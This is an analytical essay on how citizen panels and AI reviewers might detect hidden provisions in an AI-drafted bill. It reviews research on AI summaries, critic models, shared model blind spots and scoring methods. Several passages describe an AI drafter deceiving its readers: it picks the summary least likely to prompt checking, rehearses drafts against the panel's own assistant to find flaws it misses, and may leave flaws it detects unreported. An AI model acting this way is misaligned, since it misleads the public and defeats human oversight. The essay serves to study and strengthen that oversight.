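An AI system that drafts a bill can also summarise it. Research on AI summaries mostly concerns accidental faults, but these still help show what readers notice. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) warns that language models explaining a privacy policy may leave out users' rights, how long a company keeps data, or the conditions for sharing it. The explanation can still look complete because it answers the user's question. A resident who asks "Do the emergency powers expire?" could likewise get a correct and reassuring answer about the 90 days.

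Omissions can also follow a pattern that reviewers can't see in any single summary. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that AI summaries of European Parliament debates represented speakers unevenly depending on their speaking order, language and party. Speakers of languages with less training data fared worse even when the model worked from official translations. Reorganising the summaries around issues, positions, arguments and proposals reduced the bias from speaking order, but not the bias against those speakers.

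The best evidence on whether people notice omissions and errors comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted faults. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. Residents reading a drafter's summary might do worse with omissions, because doctors know what a message to a patient ought to contain. AI judges had particular trouble with omissions in clinical notes, and five kinds of fix, including different instructions and repeated votes, did not make them reliable on individual notes.

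Ordinary AI summaries can still be good. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles by three browsers and reached the conclusion stated in its title. But a drafter, unlike a news browser, may have a client who profits when readers misunderstand the document. The drafter's AI system could write 100 accurate summaries and submit the one least likely to make readers check the page containing the hidden provision.

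Summaries also tend to influence readers' opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people saw AI summaries that stressed either the benefits or the harms of a disputed subject. Their attitudes and support for policies were closer to the summary's position than those of people who saw no summary. The effect on attitudes was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

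### A test with four conditions

To measure what the drafter's summary does to a panel, experimenters can give the same bill to four randomly chosen groups. One gets no summary, another an accurate summary by an independent lawyer, the third the drafter's summary, and the fourth the drafter's summary with links to the text. Everyone can open the full bill, and the testers log reading times and ask about the renewal power after the vote. The results might look like this (all figures are invented):

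| Condition | Average time in the bill | Understood the renewal power | Approved the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 35 minutes | 30% | 60% |
| Independent summary | 15 minutes | 80% | 35% |
| Drafter's summary | 15 minutes | 10% | 75% |
| Drafter's summary with links | 18 minutes | 14% | 73% |

Here, residents are 20 points worse informed with the drafter's summary than with no summary, and 70 points worse informed than with the independent summary. The 70-point difference is the full effect of letting the drafter write the summary. The links recover only four points.

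Both summaries cut reading time by 20 minutes, but residents with the independent one understood the renewal power far better. Residents can therefore read less without understanding less, unless the independent lawyer has missed something. To measure the effect of such an omission, testers should plant a second provision that neither summary mentions, such as a clause on page 22 that lets the authority sell data on households' water use. If 25 per cent of residents find it without a summary and 8 per cent find it with the independent one, reading less has lowered the detection rate by 17 percentage points.

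The two summaries must have the same length and layout, and residents should not know who wrote theirs, since they might trust a summary just because a lawyer's name is on it. Testers could add a group that is told who the author is, because disclosure is itself an easy remedy. They should also run all four conditions on a clean bill, to see whether any kind of summary makes residents reject clean bills. Testing separate versions of the drafter's summary, each with one of the three faults, would show which fault does the most damage.

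Links will probably help little, because many people don't click them. In a later survey, Burnett and Kogan put a prominent link to the full measure below the ballot description, and only 6 per cent of people clicked it. In Svirsky's Facebook experiment, 56 per cent of people did not click to see the trade-off, although doing so was free. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a guide for businesses, lists summaries that expand when clicked among techniques with little or no supporting evidence, and tables of key points among those with mixed evidence.

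The drafter can also choose where the summary's links go. The words "a board vote on any extension" would naturally link to page 31, where residents would see that confirmed. A fairer test would link every defined term to its definition, so that clicking on "emergency" opens page 3.

### Official summaries and court review

In California, the attorney general, an elected party politician, writes the descriptions of citizens' ballot measures, which the law requires to be impartial. The nonpartisan Legislative Analyst writes a longer analysis for the pamphlet the state sends to voters.

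People who dislike the attorney general's wording can challenge it in court, but judges reject the challenge if reasonable people could disagree about the wording. Elmendorf and Spencer describe several cases. In 2012, a court replaced "restricts" with "prohibits" in the label for a measure that would have banned direct political donations by unions and companies. In another, judges replaced "reforms" with "change" because "reforms" implied an improvement.

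Courts are less help when every word of a summary is accurate. Proposition 209, a 1996 measure, prohibited "discrimination or preferential treatment" by public bodies. Opponents complained that the label, which used those words, hid the measure's real purpose of ending affirmative action. A trial judge agreed, but the appeal court reversed the decision because the label essentially repeated the measure's own terms. By that standard, courts would probably uphold a summary of the water bill that copied page 31 word for word, although the residents would learn nothing about page 3 from it.

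Even after a successful challenge, voters may still see the old wording. According to *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, Fresno County did not make court-ordered changes to the wording of two propositions in 2010, so its voters saw the old versions while the rest of the state saw the new ones.

It is unclear how often attorneys general have slanted their labels. Elmendorf and Spencer looked for partisan patterns in labels going back to 1974, using a readability formula and the judgements of about ten students per label. The readability scores gave little evidence that officials wrote labels strategically. Republicans wrote harder-to-read labels for very conservative measures than for centrist ones in close contests, but nothing similar appeared for liberal measures or Democratic officials. The students' judgements showed no statistically significant political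 pattern. They varied with whether a student supported the measure, so complaints of bias are weak evidence that a label is biased.

Critics have proposed having the Legislative Analyst write the labels, and a 2009 bill would have made that change. One objection is that the analyst would gain the same power over what voters see. The analyst has attracted much less criticism, but for writing long analyses, and parties would have more reason to pressure the office if it controlled the 75 words on the ballot. Having officials write the text does not end disputes either. Yost's *Ballot Initiative Experiment* describes a case in Pennsylvania, where Republican officials said the Department of State had written an unfairly biased ballot question about how to end a disaster emergency.

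A neutral author is still better than the drafter, because she gains nothing if the residents misunderstand the bill. The more serious weakness is that the drafter then has only one reader to fool. If twelve residents each had an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing page 3, at least one almost certainly would. A summariser twice as perceptive would miss it 40 per cent of the time, and nobody else would catch it if the residents had stopped reading. Two summarisers working separately would both miss it 16 per cent of the time, or more often if the same disguise tends to fool both. It would therefore make sense for some residents to keep reading the full bill even when the official summary is good.

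Critics of a bill can supply a second summary, though they can warn only about provisions they have found. California's pamphlet prints arguments for and against each measure, and Burnett and Kogan's experiment with endorsements suggests that information from outside groups can weaken the effect of a slanted label.

A legal penalty could discourage drafters from making false promises. For consumer contracts, American legal scholars have proposed treating a standard term as presumptively deceptive if it conflicts with what the company told the customer, and letting the customer escape that term. A similar rule for the water bill could make courts enforce the 90-day limit that the summary promised. But the rule would also give the drafter a reason to promise less, and courts would have no promise to enforce if the summary never mentioned the emergency powers.

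## Panels of reviewers and AI assistance

If nine of the twelve residents read the full water bill, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing what the definition of "emergency" does, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of them notices. The panel would then detect the provision reliably, even though each reader would usually miss it.

This calculation treats every hidden provision as equally hard to find. Suppose instead that half the provisions are easy, with each reader having a 60 per cent chance of finding each one, and the other half are so hard that no reader finds any. The average reader still finds 30 per cent, so a test of individual readers would give the same result as before. But the panel now finds nearly all of the easy half and none of the hard half, or just under 50 per cent overall.

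| One reader's chance of finding a provision | Average for one reader | Nine readers | Eighteen readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every provision | 30% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 50% for half, 10% for the other half | 30% | 81% | 92% |
| 60% for half, 0% for the other half | 30% | 50% | 50% |

If one reader finds a provision with probability p, then at least one of n independent readers finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. As p increases, this probability rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a panel loses more on provisions that are harder than average than it gains on easier ones. Any variation in difficulty therefore lowers the panel's detection rate if the average for individual readers stays the same.

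A capable drafter who rehearses against simulated readers aims for provisions that nobody finds. These tend to fool everyone for the same reason, such as not knowing how emergency contracts work. One procurement lawyer might therefore catch many provisions that nine more residents with the same gap in their knowledge would miss. Testers should report how many provisions the whole panel missed, as well as the average number missed per reader.

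### From one discovery to a majority

One resident who finds the definition cannot reject the bill alone. Suppose the bill fails only if at least five of the nine residents vote no, and only those who found the definition do so. Without discussion, the chance of rejection is about 10 per cent, although the chance that at least one resident finds the definition is 96 per cent. In most cases where someone finds it, the bill will therefore be rejected only if discussion persuades other residents to vote no.

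Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied how well groups share what only one member knows. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full set of facts. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member saw only some of the best candidate's merits, and a rival looked better to most of them, but the four could have found the best candidate by combining what they knew. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. More than 80 per cent of the fully informed groups chose the best candidate, but fewer than a quarter of the others did.

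Later experiments mostly had similar results. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than fully informed groups, and they talked much more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member knew.

Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it, which is also why a panel is good at finding things. If each person who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact that all nine know comes up 96 per cent of the time, and one that a single person knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. Groups also tend to trust a fact more when several members can confirm it. And people discount facts that contradict a preference they arrived with, which is a problem if most of the residents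 want the hardship fund.

Unlike Stasser and Titus's students, the residents all have the bill, so whoever finds the definition can point to page 3 and show how a second certificate would start another 90 days. Stasser and Stewart (1992) found that groups solving a murder mystery did better when they believed the clues proved who was guilty than when they thought they had to judge who was most likely guilty. A resident therefore has a fair chance of persuading the others if they can demonstrate the trick, but probably not if they only feel uneasy about page 3.

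Each resident could write down any concerns before the discussion, and the chair could then read them all aloud. Even a concern that only one person has will then be heard, although the others may still dismiss it.

### Early experiments with AI critics

An AI assistant might raise each resident's chance of finding the provision. Two OpenAI experiments, with models that are now long outdated, tested this idea on flaws that people had planted.

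Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise summaries of short texts such as stories and news articles. People who could see the model's criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who could not. Writers had deliberately made some of the summaries misleading, and people with assistance also found the intended flaw in these 50 per cent more often. This task is close to checking a drafter's summary of a bill, although the source texts were far shorter. The 50 per cent increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90.

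The assisted group took most of its criticisms straight from the model, about as many as unassisted people found in total. If the assisted group found 50 per cent more in all, its members must have found only about half as many flaws on their own as the unassisted group did. This could be harmless, because the model may already have listed the flaws they would have found, or it could mean that they stopped looking. To tell which, testers would have to count how often people found the flaws that the model had missed.

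In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers could consult an AI critic as they worked, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both AI critics and the research team to find.

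Human reviewers then looked for the bugs. They reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code, and could run the code. Even so, they caught far fewer bugs than ordinary ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a version trained for the task. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the humans' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their specialist knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. They add that some other people could surely have beaten the models.

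Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones. They started with its comments already on the page, often deleted some, and less often added their own, so they helped mostly by removing false alarms. A resident who works this way will make an assistant's list more accurate, but will seldom catch a provision that the assistant left out.

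### What AI reviewers find alone

Newer models are fairly good at catching planted errors in scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. His first set of errors was so easy to spot that the models caught nearly all of them. To make the errors harder to catch, he had to delete passages as well as alter them, for example by removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

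The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The gain from 71 to 93 shows that different systems catch different errors, but it is much smaller than it would be if the systems' misses were independent. With independent misses, equally difficult errors and the individual scores that Litvak reports for 11 systems, about one error in 6,500 would escape all of them, but seven of the 100 did.

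All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure they took. Without those statements, a reader should wonder whether the researchers had tried many analyses and published the one that worked, but no system raised this question. Litvak connects this with earlier research in which models struggled to identify deleted passages even when they had both the original and the edited document.

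The water authority's drafter could exploit this weakness by dropping the old law's duty to publish accounts. Giving the assistant the old law as well should help, but the earlier research suggests it may still need a list of the old duties to check one by one.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues compared 12 reviewing systems, including their own, Skepthical. It found 71 per cent of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 77 per cent in the machine learning papers. GPT-5.5, given Skepthical's instructions, found 61 and 81 per cent.

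The share of errors found depended heavily on the model and its instructions. Asked only for a referee's report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61 per cent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12 per cent. On the machine-learning papers, detailed instructions raised Gemini's score from 11 to 51 per cent. A panel that just asks an assistant whether anything is wrong with the bill may therefore get a much worse answer than the same assistant could give. A statement that an AI reviewed the bill is of little use unless it names the model and includes the instructions.

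Errors were also harder to find when the evidence lay in another document. Some of the planted errors misreported a cited paper's findings. In astrophysics, the better systems caught on average only 9 per cent of the subtlest of these and 24 per cent of the most blatant. Claude Code, an AI agent, could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, which had to retrieve them, caught 47 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system in the main comparison caught more than 27 per cent. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, probably because the other models had already learned that field's literature.

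Bills often refer to other laws. If the water bill defined "emergency" by citing a section of a different act, an AI assistant with web access might never open that act. The panel's organisers should make the assistant retrieve every law the bill cites and check that it did.

### Alarms on clean documents

An AI assistant, like a resident who marks every clause, can score well by flagging everything. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used AI to plant flaws in copies of real contracts, producing more than 7,500 doctored versions. They asked four fairly small models whether each document contained a discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90 per cent of the doctored contracts.

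In one typical category, ambiguous wording in commercial contracts, the model flagged 92 per cent of the doctored documents, but its published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 95 per cent of the clean ones. Its answers were therefore no help in telling the two apart, even though it had the original contract for comparison. The models tested are old and small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the best assistants now available.

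The models' explanations could also mislead a panel, because a resident who cannot check the law may assume that a clear explanation is correct. AI judges rated the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. When a flaw broke a law, even the best model cited the right law less than 14 per cent of the time.

Better systems raise fewer false alarms, but the figures need careful reading. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 in which a second model reviews the first one's findings to filter out mistakes. It found 60 per cent of the 90 errors the researchers planted in copies of their own papers. The researchers then examined 316 alarms it raised on published papers and confirmed 263 (83 per cent).

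That result is good for an author who wants to correct a paper, but less good for a panel that has to accept or reject a document. When the team ran the checker on 2,500 published papers, it flagged at least one mistake in 99 per cent of them, so a flag alone was almost no evidence that a paper was unsound. The panel would have to know which flags mattered, and people and the checker partly disagreed about that. Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, people considered 86 potentially serious and the checker 76, but only 62 were on both lists. A resident who read only the flags the checker marked as potentially serious would have missed 24 of the 86.

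Zubeldia and colleagues report false-positive rates below 10 per cent for most of their systems. They count the share of a system's flags on clean papers that were judged clearly wrong, mostly by AI models and automatic checks, not the share of clean papers flagged. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven each, and only 3 per cent were clearly wrong, because the "clean" papers had real flaws. A clean bill would too, so residents could spend the whole meeting on correct but trivial complaints.

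More searching can also produce more false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues gave models short instructions that named four kinds of error to look for. On astrophysics papers, these raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 61 to 69 per cent, but the share of its flags that were clearly wrong rose from 9 to 17 per cent. Much longer instructions cut that share to 3 per cent but barely improved detection over the simple request for a report.

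Checking an AI's flags also takes time. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 on each. At two minutes a comment, a resident would need about an hour and 40 minutes to check that many, longer than it would take to read the 40-page bill. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong.

An assistant can also give false reassurance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ContractEval*, asked 19 models to find particular types of clause, such as renewal terms, in 102 commercial contracts. If a contract had no such clause, the model was supposed to answer "no related clause". GPT-4.1 gave that answer wrongly at a rate of 7 per cent, and one small open model at 31 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was only 1 per cent, but it did worse than GPT-4.1 on the overall score, which combines missed clauses with false finds. Nobody had hidden anything in these contracts, and the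 models were told what to look for. A resident who asks whether the bill lets anyone avoid a board vote, and is told no, may be less likely to read page 3 than if she had never asked.

### Blind spots that models share

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman compared people and AI models on a different legal task. They took three real contracts, withheld one clause from each, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Participants read the rest of the contract and chose one of four answers. Ordinary readers were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for 48 lawyers and judges and 88 per cent for six leading models.

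This does not show that the models would be better at finding a harmful clause, because they predicted a clause they could not see, whereas a reviewer has to understand one on the page. But the errors show which clauses the models tend to predict. In a second test with 119 recent contracts, the models averaged 87 per cent, and all six missed the same five contracts. If their errors had been independent, six models with that average would all miss only about one contract in 200,000.

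In each of the five, the hidden clause reversed the usual rule. One let a company pass on its licence to anyone without asking the owner. Across all 119 contracts, the models were right 94 per cent of the time when the clause followed the usual rule and 60 per cent of the time when the clause reversed that rule. Arbel and Hoffman used a model to sort the clauses into these two groups and treat the comparison as suggestive. Even so, models from different companies seem biased towards similar readings. On two of the five contracts, all six chose the same wrong answer.

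A panel might use those expectations to find planted provisions. Its assistant could hide each clause of the water bill from several models, have them predict it, and mark where the real clause differs. The models would probably predict an ordinary definition of "emergency", so the words about certifying that an event may recur should stand out. Arbel and Hoffman did not test this use, and it would produce false alarms wherever an honest drafter had a good reason for an unusual rule.

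People do not always make the same mistakes as models. One of the three original contracts concerned bottles for a tea company, and a follow-up question asked what price the manufacturer could charge for unsold stock. In 84 runs where a model had answered the main question correctly, it got the follow-up wrong every time, and in 81 of them it chose the same wrong answer. People did much better. Arbel and Hoffman suspect that the models relied too heavily on the price list at the start of the contract. A reader of the water bill could make a similar mistake by relying on page 31.

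How much models overlap depends on the task. In the contract test, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 among six reviewing systems. Skepthical and Claude Code, two of the best, were almost independent on numerical and citation errors. Combining different systems is therefore worthwhile. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors, so rerunning the same system is not worthwhile.

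### When residents read with an assistant

*AI-Voyager* suggests what residents might do with an AI reviewer's output, which the figures for AI reviewers working alone do not show. Its participants read AI bills with an AI companion, whose answers included citations that opened the relevant passage at a click. The citations made participants trust the answers more but seldom led them to check the sources. One participant described citations as a way to verify sources but added, "I have not checked the sources here."

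The companion also suggested questions, which influenced what people looked at. One participant followed a suggestion about how long a company could keep data and later proposed a change on that point. This helps if the suggestions lead to the right page. But if the water authority supplied the assistant, its suggested questions could keep residents' attention on the drought plan.

Other results were more encouraging. When asked what they would change, participants mostly wanted to know how the bills would work in practice, including who would enforce them and whom they covered. One asked what a bill about automated hiring meant by "AI". Asking what the water bill means by "emergency" would similarly draw a resident's attention to the right part of the bill. But the participants were young volunteers in a session of under an hour, and because they all used the AI, the study cannot show whether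 people would have noticed more or less without it.

An assistant could raise a panel's average detection rate and still make it weaker against a capable drafter. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant flags 70 per cent of hidden provisions. Residents recognise nearly all of those, but they read less closely elsewhere:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One resident, provisions the assistant flags | 30% | 90% |
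| One resident, provisions the assistant misses | 30% | 10% |
| One resident, average for all provisions | 30% | 66% |
| Nine residents, provisions the assistant misses | 96% | 61% |

The average more than doubles, so the assistant would look like a success in a test with a representative mix of provisions. But a drafter who knows which provisions the assistant misses will plant only those, and the panel has become much worse at catching them. Testers should report separate detection rates for the provisions the assistant catches and those it misses.

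### When the drafter has the same model

A drafter with access to the panel's assistant can test drafts on it in private, as the AI lobbyist did with its critic. The danger is greatest if the drafter and the assistant are the same model with the same instructions, because the private test is then almost identical to the assistant's review.

Using the same model as drafter and assistant could still help, because a weaker assistant from another company might not be capable enough to detect the drafter's trick. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them, so that the critic would have any information the writer had about its mistakes. But they also found signs that models could detect flaws without describing them, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. The assistant might therefore detect the trick without reporting it to the residents.

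Using several models from different companies, with instructions the drafter has not seen, would be safer. Keeping the choice of models secret offers little protection by itself, because a drafter can rehearse against all the well-known ones. Secret instructions may offer more, since changing only the instructions shifted some models' detection rates by 40 percentage points in Zubeldia and colleagues' test. The panel's organisers, not the water authority, should choose the models and instructions.

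Some residents could also read the bill without an assistant. In the invented example, if three of the nine did so and kept their 30 per cent chance, the panel would find 82 per cent of the provisions that the assistant misses, up from 61 per cent. It would still find almost as many of the provisions that the assistant flags, because the other six residents would see those flags. Alternatively, all nine could read the bill and write down their concerns before anyone opens the assistant. That would keep the full 96 per cent if they read as carefully as they would without an assistant, but they may read less carefully if they know they will have one later.

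## Scoring detection when harm is disputed

A planted bug that makes a voting machine miscount is wrong no matter who reads the code. But some residents would defend the water bill's definition of "emergency" even after they understood what it does. A test that counts every unflagged clause as a miss will score those residents as fooled.

Their position is reasonable. Suppose the town has had three droughts in five years, and its board often lacks a quorum. Powers that lapse after 90 days could then run out in the middle of a dry summer. A resident who fears dry taps more than an overbearing administrator might want the administrator to renew the powers without a board vote, particularly if a court can review each certificate. The clause is a hidden provision whether or not it is harmful, because the drafter concealed its effect. The answer key therefore needs a separate rule for deciding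 whether it is harmful.

### Four standards for the answer key

The simplest rule is to judge a provision by what the drafter intended. Testers have the drafter's instructions, so they can apply it without debate. For example, the answer key in the lobbying study by Dogra and colleagues recorded which company the AI lobbyist was trying to help. Under this rule, the definition is harmful if the drafter wrote it to free the administrator from board votes. But reviewers see only the text. An honest drafter who worried about the board's attendance could write the same definition, and a resident who flagged it would score a hit in the first case and a false alarm in the second.

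Testers could instead ask five independent lawyers to judge the clause. They would notice if it did not work as the drafter planned, which scoring against the drafter's intent would not reveal. They would probably agree that the definition allows indefinite renewal, but they might split three to two on whether a town should accept that. Legal training helps much more with the first question than with the second, so the result could depend on which lawyers the testers chose. Lawyers who read the bill without help might also miss the trick, and the testers would then have to explain it before asking for a judgement.

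A third approach uses the residents' stated interests. Before residents see the bill, testers ask them whether the administrator should be able to keep emergency powers for more than 90 days without a board vote. Failing to flag the definition then counts as a miss only for residents who said no. This allows for different values, but a general question is a poor guide to what people will accept in a particular bill. A resident who said no may also believe that the taps must never run dry, and might accept longer emergency powers for that reason. In the Swiss pension experiment, some packages won a majority among voters who had called the cuts in them unacceptable. The question could also alert residents to the hidden provision, so testers would need to ask it weeks before showing them the bill, among many other questions.

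The last standard is whether residents change their vote once they understand the clause. They vote, read an explanation of page 3, and vote again. Anyone who switches from yes to no evidently lacked information that mattered to them. However, the explanation may also persuade people. A paragraph about unchecked power would probably change more votes than one about continuity of supply, so whoever writes the explanation partly determines the answer key. This standard also overlooks residents who dislike the clause but vote yes both times because they want the hardship fund. The clause counts as harmless to them even if they would remove it given the choice. Testers can reduce these problems by having a defender and a critic of the clause agree on the explanation, and by adding a separate vote on the clause.

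The choice of standard changes the detection rate even when the residents' behaviour stays the same. Suppose five of the twelve residents flag the definition. Eight residents had said beforehand that they opposed such powers, including four of the five who flagged it. Those four vote no because of the clause, and three other residents switch to no after the explanation.

| Standard | Residents for whom the clause is harmful | How many of them flagged it | Detection rate |
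|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter's intent | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Experts, three of five object | 12 if a majority decides, none if four must agree | 5, or not applicable | 42%, or no rate |
| Residents' stated interests | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Change of vote | 7 | 4 | 57% |

The best scoring standard depends on the study's purpose. Scoring by the drafter's intent measures whether the concealment worked, while scoring by the residents' interests or votes measures whether it harmed them. A study should therefore state its standard next to its detection rate.

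### How far lawyers agree

Research on unfair contract terms gives some idea of how often expert judges would disagree. In *AGB-DE* (Braun and Matthes, 2024), consumer lawyers from two German organisations assessed 3,764 clauses from 93 consumer contracts. They marked a clause as potentially void if they thought a consumer could successfully challenge it in court. At the start, two of the lawyers assessed the same small set of clauses and agreed on 76 per cent of them.

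All the disagreements were about how to interpret statutes or court rulings, not about what the clause meant. Many involved vague legal terms. German law voids "unreasonably long" payment deadlines, for example, and lawyers can disagree about how long that is. This supports splitting the answer key for the water bill into two parts. One would record what the definition allows, which lawyers may well agree on, and the other whether that is acceptable.

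The lawyers then agreed on shared interpretations and adopted a rule of resolving doubtful cases in the consumer's favour. Such a rule makes an answer key more consistent, but not more correct. Braun and Matthes also warn that lawyers who work for consumer organisations may read the law more favourably to consumers than a company's lawyer would. If a similar rule counted doubtful clauses in the water bill as harmful, the definition would go in the key and anyone who defended it would be scored as wrong.

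Expertise does not guarantee agreement. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) measured how consistently different groups identified issues in contracts, using a statistic for which 1 means perfect consistency. Senior lawyers scored 0.72, junior lawyers 0.77 and outsourced legal reviewers 1.0. The statistic tends to rise with group size, so the comparison is rough, but these scores give no reason to expect more senior judges to settle a disputed answer key.

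A raw percentage can also make agreement look better than it is. If two judges each answer yes 90 per cent of the time at random, they will agree on 82 per cent of cases. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective* (2023) reports a kappa of 0.64 for people who labelled contract sentences fair or unfair; a third person decided the disputed ones. Braun's *I beg to differ* reviewed 29 publications on labelled legal data and found an average kappa of 0.76.

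The same check casts doubt on the 75.3 per cent agreement among evaluators of the AI lobbyist's amendments. On each of the four questions, between 81 and 97 per cent of answers were favourable. People answering at random at those rates would agree about 79 per cent of the time on average. If the 75.3 per cent is an average over separate questions, it is no better than chance. If it is the share of amendments on which two evaluators gave the same answer to every question, it is well above chance. Either way, the evaluators considered only 82.6 per cent of the planned benefits substantial, so a key based on their judgement would have been shorter than one based on the lobbyist's intent.

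Kappa can mislead in the other direction when nearly every case has the same answer. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, planted errors in legal citations so that the cited case or page no longer supported the claim. Three legal analysts labelled ten citations from legal briefs and were unanimous on eight, yet kappa was −0.07. Those figures are possible only if 28 of the 30 labels were the same and the two dissents fell on different citations. Chance agreement is then about 88 per cent, slightly above the observed pairwise agreement of 87 per cent. An answer key of almost entirely harmful clauses would have the same problem, so judges should also assess a fair number of harmless ones.

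Testers also need to know whether judges disagree about values or have overlooked something. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) describes a way to check. Law students labelled parts of EU laws, learned where they had disagreed but not what the others had answered, and then reconsidered. Agreement on the wording of exceptions rose from 0.61 to 0.79 on a scale similar to kappa, so many of those disagreements were probably slips. Agreement on "if-then" rules fell from 0.78 to 0.74. If lawyers still disagree about the water bill after a second look, testers can more safely treat the clause as disputed.

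### Choosing first and judging afterwards

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Tampered ML*, which tests planted flaws in machine-learning experiments. They used AI to turn published experiments into short proposals and to write a second version of each proposal with one flaw. In a typical pair, the edit changed only 2 per cent of the text. AI models then had to choose the sounder version, a task that assumes the edited version really is worse.

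To test that assumption, the researchers gave 210 pairs to people with graduate training in machine learning. Each person saw both versions of a pair in random order, with the differences highlighted, and chose the sounder one or answered "unclear". The researchers then revealed the intended flaw, and the person rated it "valid" (real and consequential), "ambiguous" (plausible but uncertain) or "invalid" (not a real flaw).

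| First choice | Pairs | Flaw rated valid | Ambiguous | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 123 | 114 (93%) | 9 | 0 |
| Flawed version | 73 | 46 (63%) | 14 | 13 |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 (43%) | 4 | 4 |

The reviewers rated 166 of the 210 flaws valid. The sample over-represented pairs that strong AI models had got wrong, and after correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86 per cent of the flaws in the whole collection are valid. In most of the other cases, the reviewer agreed that the edit changed the experiment but not that it clearly made the experiment worse. One wrote that "both are valid choices". The German lawyers similarly disagreed about the standard to apply, not about what the clause meant.

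Reviewers make the first choice before anyone says which version is flawed, so it is harder to influence than the second rating. In 46 of the 73 human judgements that first favoured the flawed version, the reviewer accepted the flaw after the reveal. Some reviewers had probably missed a real flaw, but others may have deferred to a confident explanation. The study did not give reviewers explanations of invented flaws in sound experiments, so it cannot show how often an explanation alone persuades people. Only one person reviewed each pair, so it also cannot show how often two reviewers would agree.

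For the water bill, testers could show people the planted definition beside an ordinary one, ask which they prefer, then explain the difference and ask for a rating. These people should not be on the panel whose detection rate is being tested, because highlighting the definition would reveal the planted provision. AI models would be cheaper judges, but their choices can depend on the order of the two versions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in about 66 per cent of individual comparisons, but it chose the original in both orders for only 43 per cent of pairs.

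### Combining detection and false alarms

Once the key is settled, testers need a way to compare panels that flag bills at different rates. Suppose one panel catches 70 per cent of doctored bills and wrongly flags 30 per cent of clean ones, while another catches 28 per cent and wrongly flags 5 per cent. It is hard to tell from these rates which panel is better at distinguishing doctored bills from clean ones.

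Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", separates this ability from the general readiness to flag. Suppose every bill produces some level of suspicion, and the panel flags a bill when suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion varies from bill to bill, following one bell curve for clean bills and another of the same width for doctored ones. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

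d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For the first panel, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.30) is −0.524, so d′ is about 1.05. The second panel's d′ is almost the same. The two are about equally good at telling the bills apart, but the second needs stronger grounds before it objects. A d′ of 0 would mean that the panel could not distinguish doctored bills from clean ones at all.

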